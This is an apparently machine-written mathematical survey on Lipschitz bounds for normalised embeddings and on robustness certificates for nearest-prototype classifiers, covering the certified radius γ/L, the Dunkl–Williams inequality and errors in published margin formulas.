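# Lipschitz continuity of normalised embeddings and robustness certificates for metric-based classifiers

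## Metric-based classifiers, normalised embeddings and certified radii

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a trained model give a different answer. Such changes rarely occur by chance, but Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that an attacker can find them with little computation.

A robustness certificate is a number computed for a single input, together with a proof that no change to the input smaller than that number alters the model's prediction. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has tried, which tests against known attacks cannot do. Metric-based classifiers decide by comparing distances between vectors, so simple geometry gives the distance a vector must move before the decision flips. But an attacker changes the input, so the hard part of certifying these classifiers is relating that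 distance to the size of the input change.

### Classification by the nearest prototype

A metric-based classifier consists of an encoder and a list of reference vectors, usually one per class, known as prototypes in the few-shot literature. The encoder is a neural network f that maps an input x, such as an image or a sound recording, to a vector f(x), its embedding. The classifier assigns x to the class whose prototype is nearest to f(x).

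Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, proposed the best-known version. They wanted a model to recognise classes that were absent from its training data, given only a handful of labelled examples of each. Those examples form the support set. If S_k is the part of it that belongs to class k, the prototype of that class is the mean

c_k = (1/|S_k|) · Σ f(x), summed over the examples x in S_k.

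Adding a class therefore requires no retraining, only averaging the encoder's outputs for its examples. The method is still in use. *IPEC* (2026) starts from the same mean and Euclidean distance, then refines the prototypes while the classifier is running.

Other fields use much the same method under other names. Speaker identification systems store an "enrolment vector" or "centroid" for each person they should recognise. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2024) compute it from one, five or ten recordings per speaker in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*. *Can Vision Transformers with ResNet's Global Features Fairly Authenticate Demographic Faces?* (2025) applies the nearest-prototype rule to faces. Image retrieval uses the same geometry, with single stored images instead of class means as the reference vectors.

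Zero-shot image classification needs no labelled images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that an image and its caption receive similar embeddings. The prototype of a class is the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet". On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. For that dataset, Radford and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of 80 differently worded phrases per class, which raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a single phrase.

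### When Euclidean distance and cosine similarity agree

Many of these systems normalise their embeddings. If z(x) is the raw output of the network, the normalised embedding is f(x) = z(x)/|z(x)|, where |·| denotes Euclidean length. Every f(x) lies on the unit sphere, so only its direction carries information. Cosine similarity normalises as part of the comparison, by dividing the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) writes CLIP's decision rule in this form.

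Whether it matters which of the two measures a classifier uses depends on the prototypes. Let g be the vector to classify and c a prototype. Then

|g − c|² = |g|² + |c|² − 2 g·c.

The squared distance between an embedding g and a class prototype c is |g|² − 2g·c + |c|². The term |g|² is the same for every class, and so is |c|² if all prototypes have length one. The nearest prototype is then the one with the largest inner product g·c. Cosine similarity divides that inner product by |g|, which is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype also has the highest cosine similarity.

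This argument does not require g to have length one. Qi, Brown and Lowe (2017), in *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights*, state the equivalence for the case where both vectors are normalised, but Westerhoff, Atefi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Weight Imprinting*, point out that normalised prototypes are enough. The weaker condition is useful here because an important family of certificates replaces f(x) with a smoothed embedding g(x), the mean of f over many noisy copies of the input, and a mean of unit vectors usually has length less than one.

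The same fact about means causes trouble on the other side of the comparison, because prototypes are means as well. Take two classes in the plane, with two support embeddings each:

- Class A has (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Their mean is (0.6, 0), of length 0.6.
- Class B has (0.96, 0.28) twice. Its mean is the same vector, of length one.

The vector g = (1, 0) points in the same direction as A's prototype, so its cosine similarity is 1 with A and 0.96 with B, and classifying by cosine similarity gives A. But its distance is 0.4 to A's prototype and √0.08, about 0.28, to B's, so classifying by Euclidean distance gives B. If we rescale A's prototype to (1, 0), both rules give A.

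Real prototypes vary in length a good deal. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own*, averaged unit embeddings of aircraft photographs and found a typical length of 0.84 for the mean of two images, 0.72 for five and 0.65 for twenty. They also give the exact relation. If ρ is the average inner product between embeddings of different images in the class, the mean m of n embeddings satisfies

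|m|² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ.

With ρ = 0.4, roughly the value in their data, a prototype averaged from five images has length √0.52, or about 0.72, which matches the measured value. Prototypes tend to be longer for classes with fewer examples and for classes whose examples are more similar.

Kim and Baek then adjust the prototypes' lengths without changing their directions. They rescale every prototype to length one, lengthen those of classes with few images, and choose the class with the largest inner product. On the aircraft data, their chosen setting raised accuracy on newly added classes from 42.25% to 56.85% and lowered it on the original classes from 83.17% to 78.03%.

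Published descriptions are not always careful about rescaling the mean embedding to length one. Qi and colleagues average the embeddings and rescale the result. Korzh and colleagues give the plain mean but state that the centroid has length one, which is true only if all the embeddings coincide; their formula needs a final division by the length of the mean. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first certificates for few-shot classifiers of this kind, uses plain means and Euclidean distance. This is consistent, but the certificate covers the Euclidean decision, so anyone who runs the same model with cosine similarity has to rescale the prototypes and recompute the certificate.

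The choice seems to affect accuracy less than it once did. Snell and colleagues found in 2017 that Euclidean distance clearly beat cosine similarity. Westerhoff and colleagues, using frozen pretrained encoders on twelve image tasks, measured an average accuracy of 86.79% for normalised class means and 86.64% for the nearest mean without normalisation. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Snell and colleagues trained their encoder with the distance being tested.

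### From a distance between embeddings to a certified radius

Certification starts with the decision boundary, the set of points in embedding space equally near to two leading prototypes. The embedding margin γ, which Pautov and colleagues call the "adversarial embedding risk", is the distance from an input's embedding to the nearest such boundary. It depends only on the positions of the embedding and the prototypes.

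A large γ guarantees nothing by itself. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, explain why: an unconstrained encoder can turn an arbitrarily small change of the input into a large jump of the embedding, straight across the boundary. A certificate therefore also needs a limit on how fast the embedding can move. The Lipschitz constant L of the encoder supplies it. L is the smallest number for which

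|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′| for all inputs x and x′.

An encoder with L = 2 at most doubles the distance between two inputs. Dividing the margin by this rate gives the certified radius, a size of input change below which the prediction provably stays the same:

r = γ/L.

The proof takes three lines. Let δ be any change to the input with |δ| < γ/L.

1. By the definition of L, |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L|δ|.
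2. Since |δ| < γ/L, the right-hand side is smaller than γ.
3. The new embedding therefore lies closer to the old one than any boundary does, so the nearest prototype is still the same.

Khan and colleagues prove the rule for any classifier on top of any embedding, and call their own theorem "somewhat trivial". The idea predates its use with prototypes. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) applies it to prototype assignments in software agents that work with company data, and credits it to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018). The paper also states two conditions. The prototypes must stay fixed, and if the bound L holds only in a neighbourhood of the input, the certificate covers only changes that stay inside that neighbourhood.

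Suppose a classifier of small grey-scale images has two prototypes, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The boundary between them is the vertical axis. A smoothed embedding at (0.6, 0.3) lies 0.6 from that axis, so γ = 0.6. If the smoothed encoder has L = 2, the certified radius is 0.6/2 = 0.3. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between zero and one, changing every pixel by 0.01 moves the input a Euclidean distance of 28 × 0.01 = 0.28, so the certificate covers it. With L = 30 the radius would be 0.02, which allows a change of only about 0.0007 per pixel if every pixel changes equally.

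The radius r depends only on the ratio of γ to L. Multiplying all embeddings and prototypes by ten multiplies both γ and L by ten and leaves r unchanged. For a similar reason, lowering L during training does not automatically increase the radius. Khan and colleagues observe that a tighter constraint on L also pulls the embeddings together, which shrinks the margins.

The rule also makes r only a lower bound on the smallest change that flips the decision, which can be far larger. L describes the worst case over all inputs and directions, but near a given input the encoder's output may change much more slowly, or move in a direction that leads away from the boundary. Pautov and colleagues describe r as the minimum distortion required to change the prediction, which is therefore too strong.

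### Certified accuracy, and what a certificate leaves open

A certified radius r applies to a single input, so researchers compare models by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which r exceeds a stated size. For example, if a speaker-identification system gets 80 of 100 test recordings right, and 50 of those 80 have a radius above 0.3, its certified accuracy at 0.3 is 50%. Because r can understate the true distance to a wrong answer, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust at that radius.

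Suppose that five of the 20 misidentified recordings also have a radius above 0.3. They add nothing to the score, although their certificates are valid. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the system has mistaken an impostor for an account holder, the certificate guarantees that it will keep making that mistake under every small change to the recording.

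Robustness and certifiability are different properties. A model can be hard to fool without anyone being able to prove it, and a linear classifier has an exact certified radius that may be too small to be useful. Most deep encoders have the first problem. An ordinary feed-forward network built from standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant L before normalisation, but nobody knows its value because computing it exactly is intractable in general, even for two-layer networks. The product of the layers' constants is an easy upper bound, but it is usually so large that the resulting radius is nearly useless.

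The methods in competition differ mainly in how they get around this:

- Randomized smoothing, the approach of Pautov and colleagues, averages the normalised embedding over Gaussian noise added to the input, and the averaged map has a Lipschitz bound that depends only on the noise level.
- 1-Lipschitz networks, the subject of the tutorial by Brau and colleagues, consist of layers that never enlarge the distance between two inputs, so L is at most one by design.
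- Lipschitz training, the proposal of Khan and colleagues, penalises the encoder whenever a randomly sampled neighbour of a training input violates the desired bound, which is cheap but proves nothing about the neighbours that the training never sampled.
- Certifying the decision directly does without L for the embedding, for example by taking a majority vote of the classifier's predictions over noisy copies of the input.

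Khan and colleagues acknowledge their method's limits and call their robustness results empirical. The results show how much the encoder matters. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they attacked six models with projected gradient descent, which searches for a harmful perturbation in many small steps. At an attack strength of 0.20, the prototype classifier with a Lipschitz-trained encoder kept about 52.9% accuracy, while all the models with unconstrained encoders essentially collapsed, including the one with the same kind of prototype classifier.

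## What dividing by the norm does to a Lipschitz constant

The certified radius γ/L requires a Lipschitz constant L for the normalised embedding f(x) = z(x)/|z(x)|. Normalisation is easy to analyse, unlike the network that produces z. It shrinks differences between long vectors and magnifies differences between short ones, and it has no finite Lipschitz constant on the set of nonzero vectors.

### The derivative of normalisation

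Write u = z/|z| for the direction of z, and move z by a small step h. To first order the length of z changes by u·h, the part of the step that points along z. The quotient rule then gives the change in z/|z|:

h/|z| − z(u·h)/|z|² = (h − u(u·h))/|z|.

The Jacobian, the matrix that turns a small step in z into the resulting change of the output, is therefore

J(z) = (I − uuᵀ)/|z|,

where I is the identity matrix. *SimpleGPT* (2026) and *Right Makes Might* (2026), two papers on training language models, derive the same formula.

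The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of a step along u and keeps the perpendicular part. So lengthening or shortening z has no effect on the output, while a small perpendicular step of size s moves it by about s/|z|. In two or more dimensions, the operator norm of J, the largest factor by which it can stretch a step, is 1/|z|. For example, a perpendicular step of 0.1 moves the normalised vector by about 0.02 when z = (5, 0) and by about 0.2 when z = (0.5, 0).

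Other normalisations that ignore scale have the same problem. Let N be any differentiable map with N(αz) = N(z) for every α > 0, and let J be its Jacobian. Differentiating both sides with respect to z gives α·J(αz) = J(z), so halving a vector doubles the derivative. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) applies this to layer normalisation, a standard component of language models that subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Its derivative grows as the spread of the coordinates shrinks, even if the vector is long. For example, the coordinates of (100, 100, 100) have zero standard deviation, so layer normalisation is undefined there.

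### A Lipschitz constant for vectors that are not too short

If every raw output has length at least m, normalisation is 1/m-Lipschitz on those outputs. Its Jacobian has norm at most 1/m at each of them, but that alone does not prove the result. A bound on the derivative limits the change between two points only if it holds all along a path between them, and the straight line between two long vectors can pass close to zero, where the bound fails. For example, the line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) passes through zero.

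The Dunkl–Williams inequality closes the gap. For any nonzero vectors z and z′ in an inner-product space, such as ordinary Euclidean space,

|z/|z| − z′/|z′|| ≤ 2|z − z′| / (|z| + |z′|).

If both lengths are at least m, the denominator is at least 2m, so the right-hand side is at most |z − z′|/m. No constant smaller than 1/m works, because normalising two vectors of length m multiplies the distance between them by exactly 1/m.

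The inequality comes from *A simple norm inequality*, a two-page note by Dunkl and Williams in the American Mathematical Monthly (1964). *The Dunkl–Williams Inequality in an Inner Product Space* (Mercer, 2007) uses an identity from the law of cosines that also gives a short proof. Let a and b be the lengths of z and z′, d the distance between them, and e the distance between their normalised versions.

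1. If θ is the angle between the vectors, then e² = 2 − 2cos θ and d² = a² + b² − 2ab·cos θ. Eliminating cos θ gives d² = (a − b)² + ab·e².
2. Since (a + b)² = (a − b)² + 4ab, we have (a + b)²e² = (a − b)²e² + 4ab·e².
3. Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so e² ≤ 4, and the right-hand side is at most 4(a − b)² + 4ab·e² = 4d².
4. Taking square roots gives (a + b)e ≤ 2d, which is the inequality.

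Equality holds when the two vectors have the same length or point in opposite directions. The inequality fails if the larger length replaces the average of the two. Mercer's counterexample is (1, 0) and (0, 2), whose normalised versions are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, whereas dividing their distance by the larger length gives √5/2 ≈ 1.12.

The factor 2 depends on measuring embeddings by Euclidean length. Dunkl and Williams proved their inequality for every normed space with a factor of 4, and *Some aspects of generalized Dunkl-Williams constant in Banach spaces* (2025) also credits them with the sharper Euclidean form. Alonso and Martín (2026), in *Some results on the Dunkl–Williams constant*, recount that Kirk and Smiley showed, in the same year as Dunkl and Williams's proof, that the factor 2 holds in inner-product spaces and in no other normed spaces. In a plane whose "unit circle" is a regular hexagon,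 the smallest factor that works is 9/4.

Published robustness arguments often use a constant twice as large as necessary. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which certifies systems that look up documents before answering a question, bounds the change in the normalised embedding by 2|z − z′|/m. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi, 2026) states the same bound. *ModHiFi* (2025), which is about modifying trained networks, gives the sharp constant 1/m.

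The proof in *RAGSentinel* picks up an extra factor of 2 by adding the distance between the vectors, |z − z′|, to the difference between their lengths, and then bounding that difference by |z − z′| as well. But the lengths can differ by that much only if both vectors point the same way, in which case their normalised versions are identical. The looser bound is valid, but using it as L in γ/L halves the certified radius.

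### The singularity at zero

Without a minimum length for z, the map z/|z| has no finite Lipschitz constant. For t > 0, the vectors (t, 0) and (−t, 0) are 2t apart, and normalisation sends them to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are 2 apart. The distance therefore grows by a factor of 1/t, which increases without limit as t approaches 0. At zero, z/|z| is undefined, and no choice of value would make the map continuous there.

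Software usually avoids the division by zero by adding a small constant ε to the denominator. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) points out that such layers have a finite Lipschitz constant everywhere, but this is of little use for certification because the constant is so large. The map z/√(|z|² + ε) has constant 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. With an embedding margin of 0.6 and a 1-Lipschitz network before the normalisation, the certified radius would be 0.0006.

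A certificate has to cover every input within the radius, including ones that an attacker chooses because their raw outputs are short, so it is also not enough for short vectors to be rare. *ModHiFi* reports that activation norms in trained networks stay away from zero, which is a good reason to expect normalisation to behave well, but only on ordinary inputs.

### The sphere and the ball

Projection onto the unit ball looks almost the same as normalisation and has no singularity. It replaces z by the nearest vector of length at most one:

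P(z) = z if |z| ≤ 1, and P(z) = z/|z| if |z| > 1.

Nearest-point projection onto the ball never increases the distance between two vectors, so its Lipschitz constant is one. This holds for projection onto any closed convex set, and the ball is convex because the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

The unit sphere, unlike the ball it bounds, is not convex. Normalisation sends each nonzero vector to the nearest point of the sphere, but the centre is equally near to every point, so an arbitrarily small step away from it determines which point is nearest. A set's reach is the distance within which every point has a unique nearest point in the set, and the unit sphere has reach one. *On the structure of sets with positive reach* (2016) cites a theorem of Federer's that the projection is Lipschitz within any fixed distance s smaller than the reach. A vector within distance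 s of the unit sphere has length at least 1 − s, so the Lipschitz constant there is 1/(1 − s).

The two maps agree exactly when |z| is at least one. They differ most for short vectors. The ball projection leaves (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) in place, 0.02 apart, while normalisation moves them 2 apart. But the ball projection keeps short outputs short, so a proof that assumes embeddings of length one does not apply to them. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses the ball projection and withholds a prediction when the embedding's length before projection is below one.

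P(z) and z/|z| point in the same direction, so if all prototypes have length one, swapping one map for the other does not change any prediction, except at z = 0, where z/|z| is undefined.

### Unit length does not limit the rate of change

Since all normalised embeddings lie on a sphere of fixed size, it is easy to assume that normalisation makes the encoder Lipschitz, or at least keeps its constant small. It does neither. Consider an encoder whose input is a single number x:

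f(x) = (cos ωx, sin ωx).

The embedding f(x) = (cos ωx, sin ωx), with ω > 0, always has length one, so normalising it changes nothing. The distance between two outputs is 2|sin(ω(x − x′)/2)|. This never exceeds ω|x − x′|, and the ratio of the two approaches one as x′ approaches x. The Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly ω, which can be arbitrarily large. With ω = 1,000, changing x by about 0.003 moves the embedding to the opposite side of the circle.

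The normalised embeddings all have length 1, so no two are more than 2 apart. Bounding their rate of change requires an additional method, such as the noise averaging of Pautov and colleagues, which *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) extends to general encoders, or constrained layers, which give z itself a known Lipschitz constant.

Normalising inside the network, after every layer, can make the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved this in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* for batch normalisation, which rescales each feature across a batch of inputs instead of rescaling each embedding. They represent a batch as a matrix with one column per feature. Each layer multiplies this matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves its overall size, and then scales each column to length one, so neither the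 weights nor the activations can grow. Yet for every depth there are weights for which the network's Lipschitz constant is at least C·e^(c·depth), where C and c are positive and independent of the depth.

The growth again comes from the factor 1/|z|. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix can combine two nearly parallel columns into a very short one. The next normalisation stretches that column back to length one, which also magnifies any small error in it. The proof starts from two almost identical batches, one with linearly dependent columns and the other with barely independent columns. The layers gradually make the second batch's columns clearly independent, while the first batch's columns stay dependent, so the outputs end up a fixed distance apart.

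The large constant in Soleymani and colleagues' construction reflects real sensitivity, not just a pessimistic bound. They add a linear classifier and show that an exponentially small perturbation flips its decision, even though the original input had a comfortable margin. However, they designed these networks to behave badly. In their experiments, pairs of nearby inputs drawn at random showed almost no growth with depth, so random testing would not have revealed the problem.

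### How far an embedding can turn

Suppose now that the second ingredient is in place and the raw network z is K-Lipschitz, with K known. Normalisation still has no global constant, but for a given input there is a useful local bound. Let R = |z(x)| be the raw length at x, and let the input change by at most r, where r < R/K. Then the embedding turns by an angle of at most

arcsin(Kr/R).

The proof is a piece of plane geometry:

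1. Because z is K-Lipschitz, the new raw output lies within distance Kr of z(x).
2. Since Kr < R, it cannot be zero, so its direction is defined.
3. A vector whose direction differs from that of z(x) by an angle θ of up to 90° lies at least R·sin θ away from z(x). Beyond 90° the distance is more than R, which is out of reach.
4. So R·sin θ ≤ Kr, which gives θ ≤ arcsin(Kr/R).

This is the tightest bound possible from K and R alone. If z(x) = Kx in the plane, a suitable change of size r in x produces exactly this angle. Once r exceeds R/K, the new raw output can point in any direction, so the bound no longer applies.

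On the unit sphere, rotating an embedding by θ moves it a straight-line distance of 2·sin(θ/2). A simpler bound on that distance is 2Kr/R. *LORE* (2025), a method for making image encoders robust, uses this bound to compare an encoder before and after fine-tuning. The table shows both the distance and the simpler bound for K = 1 and an input change of r = 0.3.

| Raw length R | Largest angle | Largest distance moved | Simpler bound 2Kr/R |
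|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7° | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 17.5° | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 36.9° | 0.63 | 1.20 |
| 0.31 | 75.4° | 1.22 | 1.94 |

The certified radius shrinks in proportion to the embedding norm R. Suppose the embedding has to turn by 30° to reach the nearest decision boundary. A perturbation of size r then cannot change the prediction as long as Kr/R < sin 30° = 0.5, which means r < R/(2K). With K = 1, the certified radius is 1.5 for R = 3 but only 0.25 for R = 0.5. The angle to the boundary is the same in both cases, so you cannot see this difference from the normalised embeddings alone.

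The Lipschitz bound after normalisation is smaller when the raw output is long relative to how fast it can change. Scaling up all the raw outputs leaves the bound unchanged, because K grows in proportion to R.

Short raw outputs occur in practice and are more common for unfamiliar inputs. In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) trained encoders with cosine similarity on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Raw embeddings were slightly shorter for new images of those classes than for the training images, and substantially shorter for images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The researchers attribute this to training. The gradient of cosine similarity is perpendicular to the embedding, so every step lengthens it, and embeddings of common kinds of input receive the most steps. Few-shot classifiers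 handle classes absent from training, so they may well get short raw embeddings and, for a given K, weak certificates. However, Draganov and colleagues did not constrain K, so their measurements do not show how much certified radius such inputs would lose.

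## How far an embedding lies from the nearest decision boundary

The certified radius γ/L also depends on the embedding margin γ. Unlike the Lipschitz constant of a deep encoder, γ has an exact formula that takes only a few arithmetic operations. The two main papers on certifying smoothed embeddings both contain an error in this formula, and both compare the embedding with too few prototypes.

### The distance to the boundary with one rival

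Let g be the embedding to certify, c_1 its nearest prototype and c_k the prototype of a rival class. For any point p in embedding space, define

D(p) = |p − c_k|² − |p − c_1|².

D is positive where c_1 is nearer and negative where c_k is nearer, so the boundary between the two classes is the set where D(p) = 0. Expanding both squares gives

D(p) = |c_k|² − |c_1|² − 2p·(c_k − c_1).

The |p|² term cancels, so D is a linear function of p plus a constant. The boundary is therefore a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The distance from g to the boundary follows in four steps.

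1. Moving the embedding from g to g + h changes D by −2h·(c_k − c_1).
2. An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so D falls by at most 2|h|·|c_k − c_1|.
3. To reach the boundary, D has to fall from D(g) to zero, so |h| must be at least D(g)/(2|c_k − c_1|).
4. A step parallel to c_k − c_1, the direction from the predicted prototype to its rival, reaches the boundary at exactly that length.

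The distance is therefore

γ_k = (|g − c_k|² − |g − c_1|²) / (2|c_k − c_1|).

For example, take c_1 = (1, 0), c_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (0.8, 0). The squared distances from g are 0.04 to c_1 and 0.68 to c_2, and the prototypes are √0.8 ≈ 0.894 apart. The distance from g to the boundary is therefore (0.68 − 0.04)/(2 × 0.894), or about 0.358. If a classifier has no encoder and compares raw inputs with its prototypes, L is one and this distance is the certified radius for a two-class problem.

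When both prototypes have length one, |c_k|² and |c_1|² cancel as well, and the formula becomes

γ_k = g·(c_1 − c_k) / |c_1 − c_k|.

The boundary now passes through the origin. If the smoothed embedding g has length ρ and its direction makes an angle φ with the boundary, its distance from the boundary is ρ·sin φ. This distance is at most ρ, so a short smoothed embedding has a small margin even if it points in the ideal direction.

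Without smoothing, an encoder's normalised embeddings have to stay on the sphere, so the nearest boundary point they can reach is slightly farther away than the flat distance. If the boundary is 30° away, the flat distance is sin 30° = 0.5, but the nearest boundary point on the sphere is 2·sin 15° ≈ 0.518 away. The flat distance is safe to use with or without smoothing.

The short formula can overstate the distance to the boundary when prototypes have different lengths. With the earlier class means (0.6, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), the embedding g = (1, 0) is nearer to the second. The full formula puts the boundary 0.088 away, while the short formula gives 0.79, nine times as much. Korzh and colleagues use the inner product g·(c_1 − c_k) in their certificate, but their printed definition of a centroid omits the final rescaling. Anyone who follows that definition can get a radius that is far too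 large.

### A cruder margin from the triangle inequality

There is another way to get a margin, which uses nothing but the triangle inequality. Write a = |g − c_1| and b = |g − c_k|. If the embedding moves by a distance s, its distance to c_1 grows by at most s and its distance to c_k shrinks by at most s. The prediction stays the same as long as a + s < b − s, so

(b − a)/2

is a valid margin. In the example above, a = 0.2 and b ≈ 0.825, which gives 0.312 instead of 0.358.

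The crude margin is never larger than the exact one. Let d = |c_k − c_1|. Factoring the difference of squares gives

γ_k = (b² − a²)/(2d) = (b − a)/2 · (a + b)/d.

The triangle inequality applied to c_1, g and c_k gives a + b ≥ d, so the last factor is at least one. The two margins agree if g lies on the line segment between the prototypes or on the boundary, where both margins are zero.

The same factor is large, and the crude margin is therefore much smaller than the exact distance, when g is far from both prototypes and the prototypes are close together. This is typical for smoothed embeddings of similar classes. Suppose two unit prototypes are 20° apart, and g has length 0.5 and points towards the first. The exact distance is 0.5·sin 10° ≈ 0.087, while the crude margin is about 0.029. Since the certified radius is proportional to the margin, the crude margin gives only about a third of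 the radius that the exact distance gives.

The crude margin, (b − a)/2, is still useful because it holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, whereas the exact formula relies on inner products and holds only for Euclidean distance. The crude margin also requires less information about the rivals.

### The squared denominator

Pautov and colleagues state the formula as a theorem. Their version reads

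(|c_2 − g|² − |c_1 − g|²) / (2|c_2 − c_1|²),

with the distance between the prototypes squared. The same denominator appears in the pseudocode for their algorithm, so a program written from the paper would inherit it.

Their own proof gives the unsquared form. It writes the shortest step to the boundary as Δ = γ(c_2 − c_1)/|c_2 − c_1|, a vector of length γ, and correctly derives

2(c_2 − c_1)·Δ = |g − c_2|² − |g − c_1|².

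Substituting Δ cancels one of the two factors of |c_2 − c_1|, so the left-hand side becomes 2γ|c_2 − c_1|. The last line of the proof still includes the cancelled factor.

The printed expression is γ/d, the distance to the boundary as a fraction of the distance between the prototypes. It differs from γ itself, since a change of scale multiplies γ but leaves γ/d unchanged.

For unit prototypes at an angle θ, d = 2·sin(θ/2), so the size of the error depends only on θ:

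| Angle between prototypes | Distance d | Printed value ÷ true distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.35 | 2.88 |
| 40° | 0.68 | 1.46 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 180° | 2.00 | 0.50 |

If the prototypes are more than 1 apart, the certificate is valid but smaller than it could be. The printed value is too large for prototypes less than 1 apart, so the certificate is no longer a proof. In the example with c_1 = (1, 0), c_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (0.8, 0), the printed formula gives 0.4 instead of 0.358. Moving g by 0.38 towards the boundary brings it to about (0.63, 0.34), which is 0.50 from c_1 and 0.46 from c_2, so the prediction changes even though g has moved less than 0.4.

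The dangerous case, where prototypes are less than 1 apart, is more common with plain class means because they are shorter and so lie closer together. Two prototypes of length 0.72, the typical length of Kim and Baek's five-image means, are less than 1 apart whenever the angle between them is below about 88°. Pautov and colleagues use plain means in experiments with one and with five labelled images per class. If their code follows the printed formula, the error probably inflates more radii with five images than with one.

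The proof contains a second error. It places the boundary on a ray from the origin perpendicular to the line between the prototypes, which is correct only if the prototypes have equal length. This does not affect the rest of the argument, which depends only on the direction of the shortest step to the boundary. That direction is parallel to c_2 − c_1 whatever the prototypes' lengths.

Korzh and colleagues repeat the squared denominator when they write out the older method's radius in order to compare it with their own. Their own certificate starts from a different quantity,

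φ = 1/2 + g·(c_1 − c_2)/(2|c_1 − c_2|),

where the norm is correctly unsquared. For centroids of length one, φ is simply (1 + γ_2)/2, so the paper contains the right distance in one formula and the wrong one in another.

This matters for the comparison if Korzh and colleagues computed the older radius as printed. The radius would be 29% too small for centroids at right angles, which favours the new method, and 46% too large for centroids 40° apart, which favours the old one. They describe their improvement as marginal, so errors of this size could easily change the apparent size of the gap.

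### Why every rival counts

With more than two classes, the prediction stays the same as long as the embedding remains on c_1's side of every boundary. The points where the prediction differs are those on the far side of at least one boundary, and the distance to such a union of regions is the distance to the nearest of them. The embedding margin is therefore

γ = the smallest γ_k over all rivals k.

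The decision boundary nearest to an embedding is not always the one between its two nearest prototypes. Pautov and colleagues compute only the distance to the boundary between those two, and describe it as the minimum distortion in embedding space that changes the prediction. Korzh and colleagues likewise remark that their method requires only the two closest centroids.

Take three unit prototypes in the plane, at angles of 0°, 60° and −75°, and an embedding of length ρ at −5°. The prototype at 0° is the nearest. The one at 60° comes second, at an angle of 65° from the embedding, and the one at −75° third, at 70°. The boundaries lie halfway between prototypes:

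- The boundary between 0° and 60° is at 30°, which is 35° from the embedding, so its distance is ρ·sin 35° ≈ 0.574ρ.
- The boundary between 0° and −75° is at −37.5°, which is 32.5° from the embedding, so its distance is ρ·sin 32.5° ≈ 0.537ρ.

The third-nearest prototype has a nearer boundary than the second-nearest. The second-nearest prototype always gives the smallest numerator in the formula for γ_k, |g − c_k|² − |g − c_1|², but the denominator contains the rival's distance from c_1, and a larger denominator can more than offset a slightly larger numerator. The two nearest prototypes are enough to find the nearest boundary only in special cases, such as when all the rivals are equally far from c_1.

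The two-prototype margin is only 7% too large in this example, but the error has no upper limit. Suppose the rivals move to 10° and −51°, and an embedding of length one lies at −20°. The second-nearest prototype is now the one at 10°, which is 30° away, while the one at −51° is 31° away. The distance to the boundary is sin 25° ≈ 0.423 for the rival at 10° and sin 5.5° ≈ 0.096 for the rival at −51°, so the two-prototype margin is more than four times the true distance. This can happen whenever the predicted class has a very similar class on one side and the embedding lies on the other side, towards a less similar class.

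The squared denominator makes this case worse. The prototypes at 0° and 10° are only 0.174 apart, so the printed formula gives a margin of 0.423/0.174 ≈ 2.4. No two points of the unit ball are more than 2 apart, so this margin would mean that no movement of the embedding could change the prediction, when in fact a movement of 0.1 can.

A certificate can still be valid when the margin in embedding space is overstated, because the bound L may be loose enough to offset the error. This is not guaranteed, and one can construct a noisy encoder for which the two-prototype radius fails.

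The crude margin (b − a)/2 avoids this problem because it grows with b and has no denominator that depends on the rival. The second-nearest prototype therefore always gives the smallest value, so the two smallest distances are enough to compute a valid margin. In the last example, this margin is about 0.085, while the true value is 0.096.

Checking every rival takes little computation. Classification already requires comparing g with all the prototypes, and the distances between prototypes can be stored in advance. Korzh and colleagues enrol 1,118 speakers by default and run the encoder on up to 100,000 noisy copies of each recording, so a thousand extra divisions make no noticeable difference to the running time.

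The rule can also reduce the number of encoder runs. The algorithm of Korzh and colleagues keeps drawing noisy copies until it can tell the nearest centroid from the second-nearest and the second-nearest from the third, and it abstains if it reaches the maximum number of copies first. It needs the second comparison only to identify the runner-up. Computing a lower bound on γ_k for every rival makes that comparison unnecessary, so the algorithm no longer abstains because two runners-up are almost equally distant.

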